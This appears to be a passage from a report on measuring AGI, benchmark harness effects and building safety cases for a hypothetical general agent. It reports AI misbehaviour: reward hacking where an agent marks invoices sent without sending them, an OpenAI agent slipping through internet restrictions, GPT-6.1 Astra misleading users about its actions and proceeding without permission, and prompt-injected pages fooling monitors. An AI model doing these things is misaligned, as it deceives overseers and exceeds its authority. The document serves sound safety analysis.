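| Auditory processing | Understanding speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 add up to 57. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and specialised professional knowledge out of the total, and they don't claim that it predicts how much work a system could automate.

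Hendrycks and colleagues score only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone scoring a 2026 model would have to decide what counts as memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes a new feature of its coding tool, Codex, that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier material when a job outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities rather than ways of compensating for their absence. They might therefore treat these notes like the diary of a person with amnesia and give the system few points for memory storage, even though an office worker using it would see it remember last week's instructions.

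#### When one ability is missing

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another, but taking the geometric mean does not. The geometric mean here is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so GPT-5's is zero because it scored zero on memory storage.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the simple sum on these grounds. Human abilities depend on one another, he argues, and a weak one can hold back the rest, as when poor working memory limits reasoning. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

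M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) ÷ n)<sup>1/p</sup>

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. For still lower values of p, it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages M<sub>p</sub> over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 27% and 58% on the ordinary average. (He uses 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues report.)

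Fourati's figures depend on a technical choice. He replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 rather than 0. If full marks count as 1, the scores in the table give about 15% with a replacement of one in a million and about 39% with one in a hundred, although the model's abilities are the same in both cases. A real improvement in memory has a similarly large effect. When Fourati simulates raising memory storage from 0 to 3 points out of 10, GPT-5's ordinary average rises from 57% to 60%, while its strict geometric mean rises from 0 to 54%.

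Fourati also notes that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance. The ten separate scores are more useful than any average for planning safety tests. A model with no lasting memory may be a poor personal assistant, but it can still write malicious code in a single session.

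#### Whether abilities rise together

Psychologists use "general intelligence" for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern across 39 language models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If one combination accounts for nearly all of the difference, a model's score on one test is a good guide to its scores on the others.

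For 19 models tested on the same five benchmarks, a single combination of their scores accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60% usually found in people. On a set of four benchmarks, a single combination accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. This fell to 64% among models released from September 2024, by which time developers had begun to build models specialised in step-by-step reasoning.

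The drop is based on only eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one, and Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few to confirm it statistically. The correlations also arise partly because later models were better at everything than early ones. If the drop is real, though, an assessor can infer less than before from a few test results. A high mathematics score for the example agent would be weaker evidence of how it handles contracts, so the assessor would have to test both.

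### One model with two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A harness is the software that testers put around a model to test it, much like an agent's scaffolding. ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
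| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the record grows too long, replaces earlier material with a summary ("compaction").

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published a few weeks before Astra's release, describes how the official test harness affected a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. This left the model with a list of recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the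 reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of its previous length.

The score measures efficiency as well as success, because extra actions lower it. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

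The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter measures what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table also put those figures side by side, with a footnote about Astra's harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

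The effect may not be limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The vendor's figure needs an independent check, but if it is correct, third-party software can bring out abilities that a plain test misses. To find out what the example agent could do, an assessor should therefore test it with at least the scaffolding its users will have, and treat a low score in a plain harness as weak evidence of safety.

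### Whether Astra is AGI

OpenAI's launch post calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, but the company isn't officially calling it AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

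ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. Failing its tests can therefore be strong evidence against a claim of AGI, but passing them is much weaker evidence for one. ARC Prize also designs a harder test whenever models catch up with the old one. This fits a definition of AGI that includes any skill a person can learn, since no fixed set of puzzles could cover them all, though sceptics could call it moving the goalposts.

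OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so showing that GPT-6 Astra qualifies requires comparing it with people on such work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own benchmark of this kind of work. The launch post does include other tests of professional tasks, such as AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%, but its tables compare Astra only with other models.

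### Contracts that depended on the label

For several years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

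Such a test has little to do with generality, because a narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements might pass it, and a brilliant general system could fail it if prices in its market were low.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration. The companies changed this in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights until AGI, and revenue sharing would continue until the panel confirmed it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products, including models developed after AGI, would last until 2032 regardless.

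These conditions appear to have lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. In late July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised the partnership again, but the loss of exclusivity he describes was already in the April terms.

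Brockman's remark in September therefore had no evident effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A formal declaration of AGI a year earlier could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. The AGI label might still matter in OpenAI's deal with Amazon. GeekWire reports that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment depends partly on a milestone that the public filing does not disclose. The Verge and others have speculated that the milestone is AGI, but nobody outside the deal has confirmed it.

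### Auditing who sets the definition

Aguilera Briones proposes a method, DAF-AGI, for examining the people behind a definition of AGI as well as its wording. The user first rates the definition on five criteria for how fit it is to settle public claims. The user then asks who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the rules.

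The old Microsoft contract would have done badly in such an audit. OpenAI had promoted the definition, stood to gain from a declaration and could issue one alone. The expert panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but the contractual definition remained a private matter between the two companies. ARC Prize also writes, runs and replaces its own tests, but it publishes its testing code and policy, so outsiders can at least examine its methods.

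Aguilera Briones applied DAF-AGI to the strong claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric and skill-learning definitions didn't, and neither did DeepMind's levels. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems could replace human labour. Aguilera Briones also included the view that AGI is too ill-defined for a yes-or-no answer, which neither supported nor rejected the claim.

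The exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't settle the claim about Astra. One person selected the definitions and did all the scoring, and Aguilera Briones says others need to repeat the exercise before the method counts as validated. The questions about authorship and interest are useful even without the scores. For example, a hospital that reads "AGI" in a sales brochure can ask who certified the claim.

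### Whether safety duties should depend on the label

There is a reasonable case for tying safety duties to AGI or a similar measure of breadth. A list of dangerous abilities covers only dangers somebody has thought of, which is the weakness Bostrom and Yudkowsky found in lists of good behaviour. It may also miss combinations. Suppose the example agent is only moderately good at reading stolen email, imitating a manager's writing and preparing invoices. None of these abilities would alarm an assessor, but together they are enough for fraud. A duty that applied to every sufficiently broad system would catch this case. Legislators could also explain a single threshold more easily than a dozen technical ones, and the public could more easily see whether a company had crossed it.

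Making safety precautions depend on whether a system counts as AGI would put the threshold in the wrong place. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its framework and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities without first deciding whether it was AGI. If those precautions had depended on the label, OpenAI could have released the full model while experts argued about what AGI means.

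An AGI score can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with danger. Six of the 30 points by which GPT-5 outscores GPT-4 come from auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can keep a beat, but not whether it can break into a computer network, because they set out to measure ordinary mental abilities. A regulator who used their total score to trigger safety requirements would be relying on a number that doesn't measure danger.

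The label also creates bad incentives. Under the early Microsoft contract, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI too soon. If a declaration instead brought expensive safety duties, a developer would have a reason to deny having AGI for as long as possible, and could use the competing definitions to defend its denial. A developer could also dispute the result of a hacking test, but less easily, because other people can repeat the test and see whether the system breaks in.

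An evaluation needs to consider a system's autonomy and access as well as its ability. DeepMind's researchers rate autonomy separately from performance, on a scale from a tool that a person directs to an agent that acts by itself. Access matters because an agent can do more damage with wider permissions.

Abilities, autonomy and access are therefore a better basis for most safety duties than the label AGI. The argument from unforeseen uses still justifies one duty based on breadth. If a system performs well at tasks its developer did not plan for, the developer should look for hazards beyond the planned uses. That duty would apply to the example agent today, whether or not it counts as AGI.

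### Measuring the example agent's breadth

The developer can get a useful estimate of the agent's breadth without choosing a definition of AGI. Suppose the developer runs a trial with volunteers, draws 2,000 of their tasks at random and finds that 300 fall outside coding, browsing and office work. The agent completes 210 of those 300 correctly. If the pattern holds at full use, users will give the agent about 30 million such unplanned tasks a week, and it will complete about 21 million of them correctly.

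The successes deserve as much attention as the failures, because people come to rely on an agent that is usually right. Suppose 12 of the 300 tasks concern doses of medicine, which the developer had excluded from the operational design domain. That is 0.6% of the whole sample, but at full use it would be 1.2 million requests a week. The developer can't treat such requests as unlikely just because it told users not to make them.

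The estimate depends on who takes part. If the volunteers are mostly programmers, the sample will underrepresent what nurses, landlords and teenagers will ask for. The assessor should therefore recruit some people from outside the expected market and try tasks from fields the developer never considered. The assessor also has reason to draw a new sample whenever the system gains a tool, such as a connection to a bank or a memory that lasts between sessions.

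## Writing the safety requirements and the safety case

Hazards depend on the setting, so anyone writing safety requirements for a general system has to decide how much they can specify without knowing how it will be used.

### Safety for a stated use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) calls it intractable to evaluate a general model's safety as a whole, because the model has so many applications and each brings its own risks. In aviation, regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness rules, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf similarly wants AI developers to state an operational design domain and assess the risks of each intended use separately.

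Khlaaf's version of the domain has five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. An assessor works through the combinations and asks what could go wrong in each. In one of her examples, a neural network that looks for skin cancer is more likely to miss it in people with non-white skin, because its training data underrepresent some skin tones. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" for severity and "probable" for frequency. The assessor then proposes a remedy, which becomes a safety requirement, and recalculates the risk, repeating the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

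This is a lot of work for a general system. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, 8 roles for people, 6 routes and 7 kinds of asset, which makes 5,712 combinations before the assessor considers protected characteristics. She also leaves open how to estimate the probabilities, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her method is therefore better for identifying requirements than for quantifying them.

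Khlaaf also objects that many AI developers equate "safety" with value alignment, which means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. She classes alignment as an ordinary system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety, in the engineering sense, also covers harm that a system does while working exactly as they want. If a landlord asks the example agent to find excuses for turning away tenants with children, and it does so efficiently, it serves its user well but harms those families.

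Khlaaf's distinction is harder to apply when the system's own aims may be the hazard. Requiring the example agent to stay within its authorised task gives the user what they want and also protects strangers from an agent that would break into their computers to finish a job. This requirement counts as a safety requirement in her sense if the developer derived it from a hazard and can show how it reduces the risk.

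A stricter objection is that "safe" means nothing until someone defines what counts as a failure. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature range and length of time, so they can test whether it bends under those conditions. If a developer calls a chatbot safe without defining any failure, no test could prove the developer wrong.

A system without a standard is not necessarily dangerous. A rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, and people can recognise some failures without one. If skilled testers spend a month trying and failing to make the example agent steal passwords, they have evidence about password theft but not about other failures. The developer can justify a claim of safety only for the failures it has named and the uses it has stated.

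### Connecting the model to its uses

McDermid and colleagues also insist on context, but they see a place for safety work on the model itself. They call this work "upstream" and the assessment of each application "downstream". Upstream teams, mostly at AI companies, study what a model could do or help someone do, such as carry out a cyberattack, in any setting. They rely heavily on tests. Downstream engineers begin with the hazards of one setting and trace their causes.

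An upstream team may find that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, succeed in tens of per cent of attempts, while a downstream engineer may have to show that a dangerous failure occurs no more than once in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues say the jailbreak success rate looks far from acceptable, but that its importance depends on what the model is doing.

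They suggest that upstream teams describe the general ways a model goes wrong, and that downstream engineers work out what each would mean in their application. One such problem is distributional shift, in which a model is used in conditions unlike its training data. For a self-driving car trained in France and sold in Germany, the engineers would ask whether any road signs differ, whether identical signs have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

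A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, could help with the translation. Engineers developed the method for industrial processes, and it uses guide words to prompt them to think of deviations. Suppose a small firm asks the example agent to send out the month's invoices. Four of the guide words suggest these hazards:

- **Omission:** the agent skips a customer.
- **Commission:** it bills someone who owes nothing.
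- **Too much:** it attaches the firm's entire customer list.
- **Other than:** it sends one customer another customer's invoice.

Upstream knowledge of reward hacking helps identify a hazard that the guide words might not suggest. If training rewarded reports of success, the agent might mark the invoices as sent without sending them. A suitable requirement would be that the scaffolding compares the agent's report with the mail server's record.

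McDermid and colleagues present this as a research proposal, and they expect software will have to do much of the analysis because there are too many uses for engineers to analyse by hand. The proposal still suggests a sensible way to divide the work. The developer of the example agent can write requirements for failures that matter in almost every use, such as acting outside the task, and a hospital that wants to extend the agent to drug doses would have to add its own.

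### Requirements on outcomes, behaviour and access

An outcome requirement limits what happens to people, property or data. "No user shall permanently lose a file because of the agent" would have covered the overwriting that the file-deletion rule did not cover, because it applies however the file is lost. Outcome requirements therefore help against failures nobody has imagined. They work less well when a harm takes a long time to appear or has several causes. If a firm loses a lawsuit two years after the agent misread a contract, people may never connect the two events.

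Some outcomes are also too serious for any number of them to be acceptable. McDermid and colleagues make this point about a Google DeepMind safety framework that calls for a safety case to keep incidents below a set number. For biological attacks, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest instead counting the times a safeguard has to intervene. Several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was hurt, so the developer could set a limit on interventions and learn from each one.

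A behaviour requirement limits what the system does under stated conditions, whether or not any harm follows. For example, the example agent must ask before deleting a file. Testers can check such a requirement before release and after every update, but it covers only behaviour that its writers thought to describe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company had given to some staff, failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

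Requirements on access and authority limit what the system can reach and what it may do without a person's approval. The developer might forbid the example agent from opening folders unrelated to its task. Ordinary software can enforce many of these limits, as with the approval step for payments, so engineers can verify them by ordinary methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a broad limit of this kind, under which the company trains its frontier (most capable) models without live internet access.

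Such limits can still fail. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Even a limit that works perfectly doesn't prevent harm the agent can do within its permissions, such as sending a misleading email.

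### From a hazard to a requirement

One hazard is that the example agent does something harmful outside the task its user has authorised. For instance, it might delete a colleague's archive from a shared drive when asked to free up disk space, or break into a competitor's private database when asked for the competitor's prices.

The developer must first decide how often it could tolerate this. Suppose it chooses a limit of 1 in 10 million tasks. At full use, that would permit 20 harmful actions a week, or about 1,000 a year. Each user, with roughly 1,000 tasks a year, would face about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident in that time. That might be acceptable if the typical harm were the loss of an afternoon's work, but a thousand break-ins at hospitals would be intolerable. The developer therefore applies this limit only to harms that someone can fix within a few days, and writes stricter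 requirements, mostly on access, for anything worse.

The choice of 1 in 10 million is a judgement about how much harm is worth accepting for the agent's benefits, and no calculation can show that it is right. Some of the people harmed, like the colleague with the archive, never chose to use the agent. The developer should record its reasons for choosing the number so that other people can dispute them.

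The requirement might read:

> In coding, browsing and office work in the user's own accounts, the agent shall not take a harmful action outside the authorised task in more than 1 in 10 million tasks.

Several of these words need definitions. The "authorised task" could be whatever the user asked for, plus any steps a careful colleague would take for granted. "Harmful" has to include harm to people other than the user. With these definitions, two graders who read the record of a task should reach the same verdict. If they disagree about one task in 1,000, their disagreements will be 10,000 times as common as the failures the developer permits. The developer needs to write down how to grade the disputed kinds of case before anyone sees the test results.

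An average can also stay within the limit when many harmful actions happen in a short period. If a faulty update caused 900 harmful actions in one afternoon, the agent might still finish the year within its limit of 1,000. The developer should apply the limit to each version of the agent separately, and should also limit the number of people a single task can affect, since the agent might send 5,000 harmful emails in one task.

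Checking the requirement directly would take tens of millions of test tasks. The developer can reduce that number by dividing the requirement between the model and the scaffolding. Suppose the model attempts a harmful action outside its task at most once in 100,000 tasks, and the scaffolding stops at least 99 of every 100 attempts. A harmful action would then get through at most once in 10 million tasks. Testers could measure how often the model attempts such actions on a smaller set of tasks, and test the scaffolding on thousands of attempts.

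### Drafting the safety case before the tests

This reasoning is the beginning of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer might need a safety case before training a model further.

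A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants to establish, such as that the example agent meets its 1-in-10-million limit. The evidence includes test results, design documents and records of use. The argument is the developer's explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and it usually divides the claim into smaller ones that someone can check. Without an argument, readers have to guess whether good test results are relevant to the claim.

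In many industries, McDermid and colleagues note, engineers begin the safety case early and revise it throughout the system's life. If the developer of the example agent does the same, its first draft will consist mostly of claims without evidence, and the gaps will show which tests to run:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The definitions cover the harms that matter | Graders' verdicts on recorded tasks, and complaints from trial users |
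| The model attempts a harmful action outside its task at most once in 100,000 tasks | A large random sample of tasks, with a record of every action |
| The scaffolding stops at least 99 in 100 attempts | Replays of the model's own attempts, and others that testers invent |
| The model and the scaffolding rarely fail for the same reason | Attacks that try to fool both at once |
| Ordinary use resembles the tests | A comparison of test tasks with real ones, before and after release |

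Without a draft of the safety case, a developer can easily overlook the claim about shared causes. At the assumed rate, the model would make 100 harmful attempts in 10 million tasks. Suppose ten of them came from web pages whose hidden instructions also fooled the monitor in the scaffolding. All ten would get through, along with about one of the other 90, for a total of about 11 times the agent's limit. A developer that ran its tests before writing a draft might measure both rates precisely and still not know that the model and the monitor could fail for the same reason. It would also be tempted to build the argument around the results it already had.

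McDermid and colleagues see merit in having a separate team write an opposing "risk case", which a regulator would read alongside the safety case. For the example agent, that team might look for web pages that fool both the model and the monitor. This would help counter the developer's interest in finding its own case convincing.

### Why a system might be safe enough

A safety case for a general system can rest on several kinds of argument. McDermid and colleagues discuss a scheme by Clymer and colleagues that includes arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness. Each kind depends on different evidence and fails for different reasons.

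#### The system is unable to cause the harm

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, and so needn't show that it would choose not to. A single successful break-in would disprove the claim that the example agent can't break into a well-defended network. The argument can also fail after release, because a user may give the system better tools or train it further.

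McDermid and colleagues question how strong such an argument can be when nobody can fully inspect the model. A test may fail only because the testers didn't find the right approach, so the argument depends on their skill and effort as well as on the system's limits.

It also becomes weaker as models improve, often suddenly. Suppose a network attack has five independent steps, and the model has a 40% chance of completing each one. The whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If a better model completes each step 80% of the time, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time, so doubling the success rate at each step makes the attack 32 times as likely to work. A developer that saw only the 1% figure could easily think it had a comfortable margin.

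Developers are already losing the ability to make this argument for some harms, as OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra shows. A safety case for such a model has to explain why the model won't carry out serious attacks, or why it won't succeed if it tries.

#### Safeguards prevent the harm

A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system attempted it. The evidence comes largely from attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are not supposed to contact.

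The argument also needs requirements for the safeguards, and some of OpenAI's are specific enough to check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

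An auditor could check those times against a log. But if each stage took the full 30 minutes, an agent that issued a command every five seconds could issue 720 before anyone stopped it. Monitoring at that speed can support a claim about slow harms, such as a long search for a way out of a sandbox. It does little to stop an agent from deleting a database, so the safety case would need a faster safeguard there, such as a block on the deletion command.

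A control argument fails if there is a way around the safeguards or if several of them share a weakness. It also becomes weaker as systems improve, because a more capable system may find gaps that its predecessor missed. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone were not enough to contain its most capable models.

#### The system can cause the harm but won't

A trustworthiness argument accepts that the system could cause the harm and holds that it reliably behaves as its developer intends. Evidence for this is harder to obtain than evidence about a filter or a firewall. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces four claims that Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, plans to examine. They concern "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

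1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, do not bring out subversion.
3. The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims are more useful together than separately. The fourth supports the third, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if nobody could have detected subversion. The first partly checks the second, because a model that recognises an evaluation can change its behaviour but can't change the record of what its training rewarded.

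One clear case of covert sabotage, or good evidence that the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is checking, would defeat the argument. Smaller failures would also weaken it. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that users could trust such a model with broad permissions, and it cancelled the release.

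#### Another AI system vouches for it

The scheme that McDermid and colleagues discuss also includes deference, in which an AI adviser at least as credible as human decision-makers states that the system poses no catastrophic risk. This might eventually appeal to developers whose models do work too complex for people to check, but McDermid and colleagues consider it highly questionable. An adviser that learned from the same data as the system is open to common cause failures, as is a monitor built on the same model. The developer would also need a separate safety case for the adviser.

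#### Combining the arguments

Developers can rely on different arguments at different stages. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the whole system become more important once the model has wider access. The example agent's developer might start with a safety case based mainly on control while the agent works on copied files in a sandbox. Before connecting the agent to 10 million real mailboxes, the developer will need more evidence that the agent can be trusted, because no monitor will identify the purpose of every email.

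### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

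The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check training data for tasks that would reward cheating. It also recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests, and that they set thresholds that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans from the monitors that read that reasoning. For containment, OpenAI recommends using versions of the model still in training to attack the sandboxes, and keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter.

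The review process includes something close to the risk case that McDermid and colleagues favour. 卜淑情 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, that another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run stops automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

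These measures make it harder for a team to ignore a problem, but a developer could follow every one of them without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer would also need claims with limits, like the example agent's 1 in 10 million, and an argument that its evidence supports those claims. Mowshowitz thinks fully adopting the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, which may omit the one that matters.

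David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories need the layered protections of nuclear plants and busy airports. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames the culture of AI companies more than a lack of rules. If he is right, a safety case may become one more document to finish before a deadline, and vetoes will help only if the leaders who hold them are willing to use them.

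However, part of the gap in rigour is technical, and better management would not close it. Khlaaf points out that many methods that give engineers confidence in critical software, including formal proof and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to machine-learning models. After retraining a model, a developer may measure fewer failures but usually can't explain why.

The September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and did not cover internal or public deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

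Any developer could also adopt Mowshowitz's proposal to record a misalignment incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons the attempt. At full use, the example agent could make 2,000 harmful attempts a week, of which only 20 would succeed. If an update doubled both numbers, the developer could see the rise in attempts within a day. The rise in completed actions, from about three a day to six, would take longer to distinguish from chance, and each completed action would already have harmed somebody.

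## Setting thresholds for tests and safeguards

The developer of the example agent has to decide in advance when the agent will need more tests or stronger safeguards. The threshold could be based on the amount of computing used in training, the model's capabilities, or how much harm the developer expects it to cause. Lawmakers have mostly chosen computing, while AI companies have mostly chosen capabilities. Expected harm is closest to what people care about, and nuclear engineers have set limits on it for decades, but it is very hard to estimate for a general AI system.

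### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. Engineers often estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of pieces of text the model learns from, and then by six. If the example agent's model has 500 billion weights and learned from 20 trillion pieces of text, its training took about

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

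Before training begins, the developer can calculate how much computation the run will use, and an outsider can check the figure against the chips the developer owns or rents. For example, a run of 6 × 10^25 operations would take about 87 days on 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. The total doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing tests, and a model can't lower it by performing badly on purpose.

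Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. California's SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's definitions closely.

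The example agent's model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which is well over the European threshold and under the Californian one. The revenue test spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but a firm's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A new company with rich investors and no sales could train an enormous model and avoid the heaviest duties.

Training compute is only loosely related to harm. A trillion operations count the same whether the model is learning chess or virology. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, for instance by training a small model on a large one's answers. Improvements made outside training don't count toward the threshold, even though changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must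 examine their models more closely, but not which safeguards a model needs.

#### Perplexity

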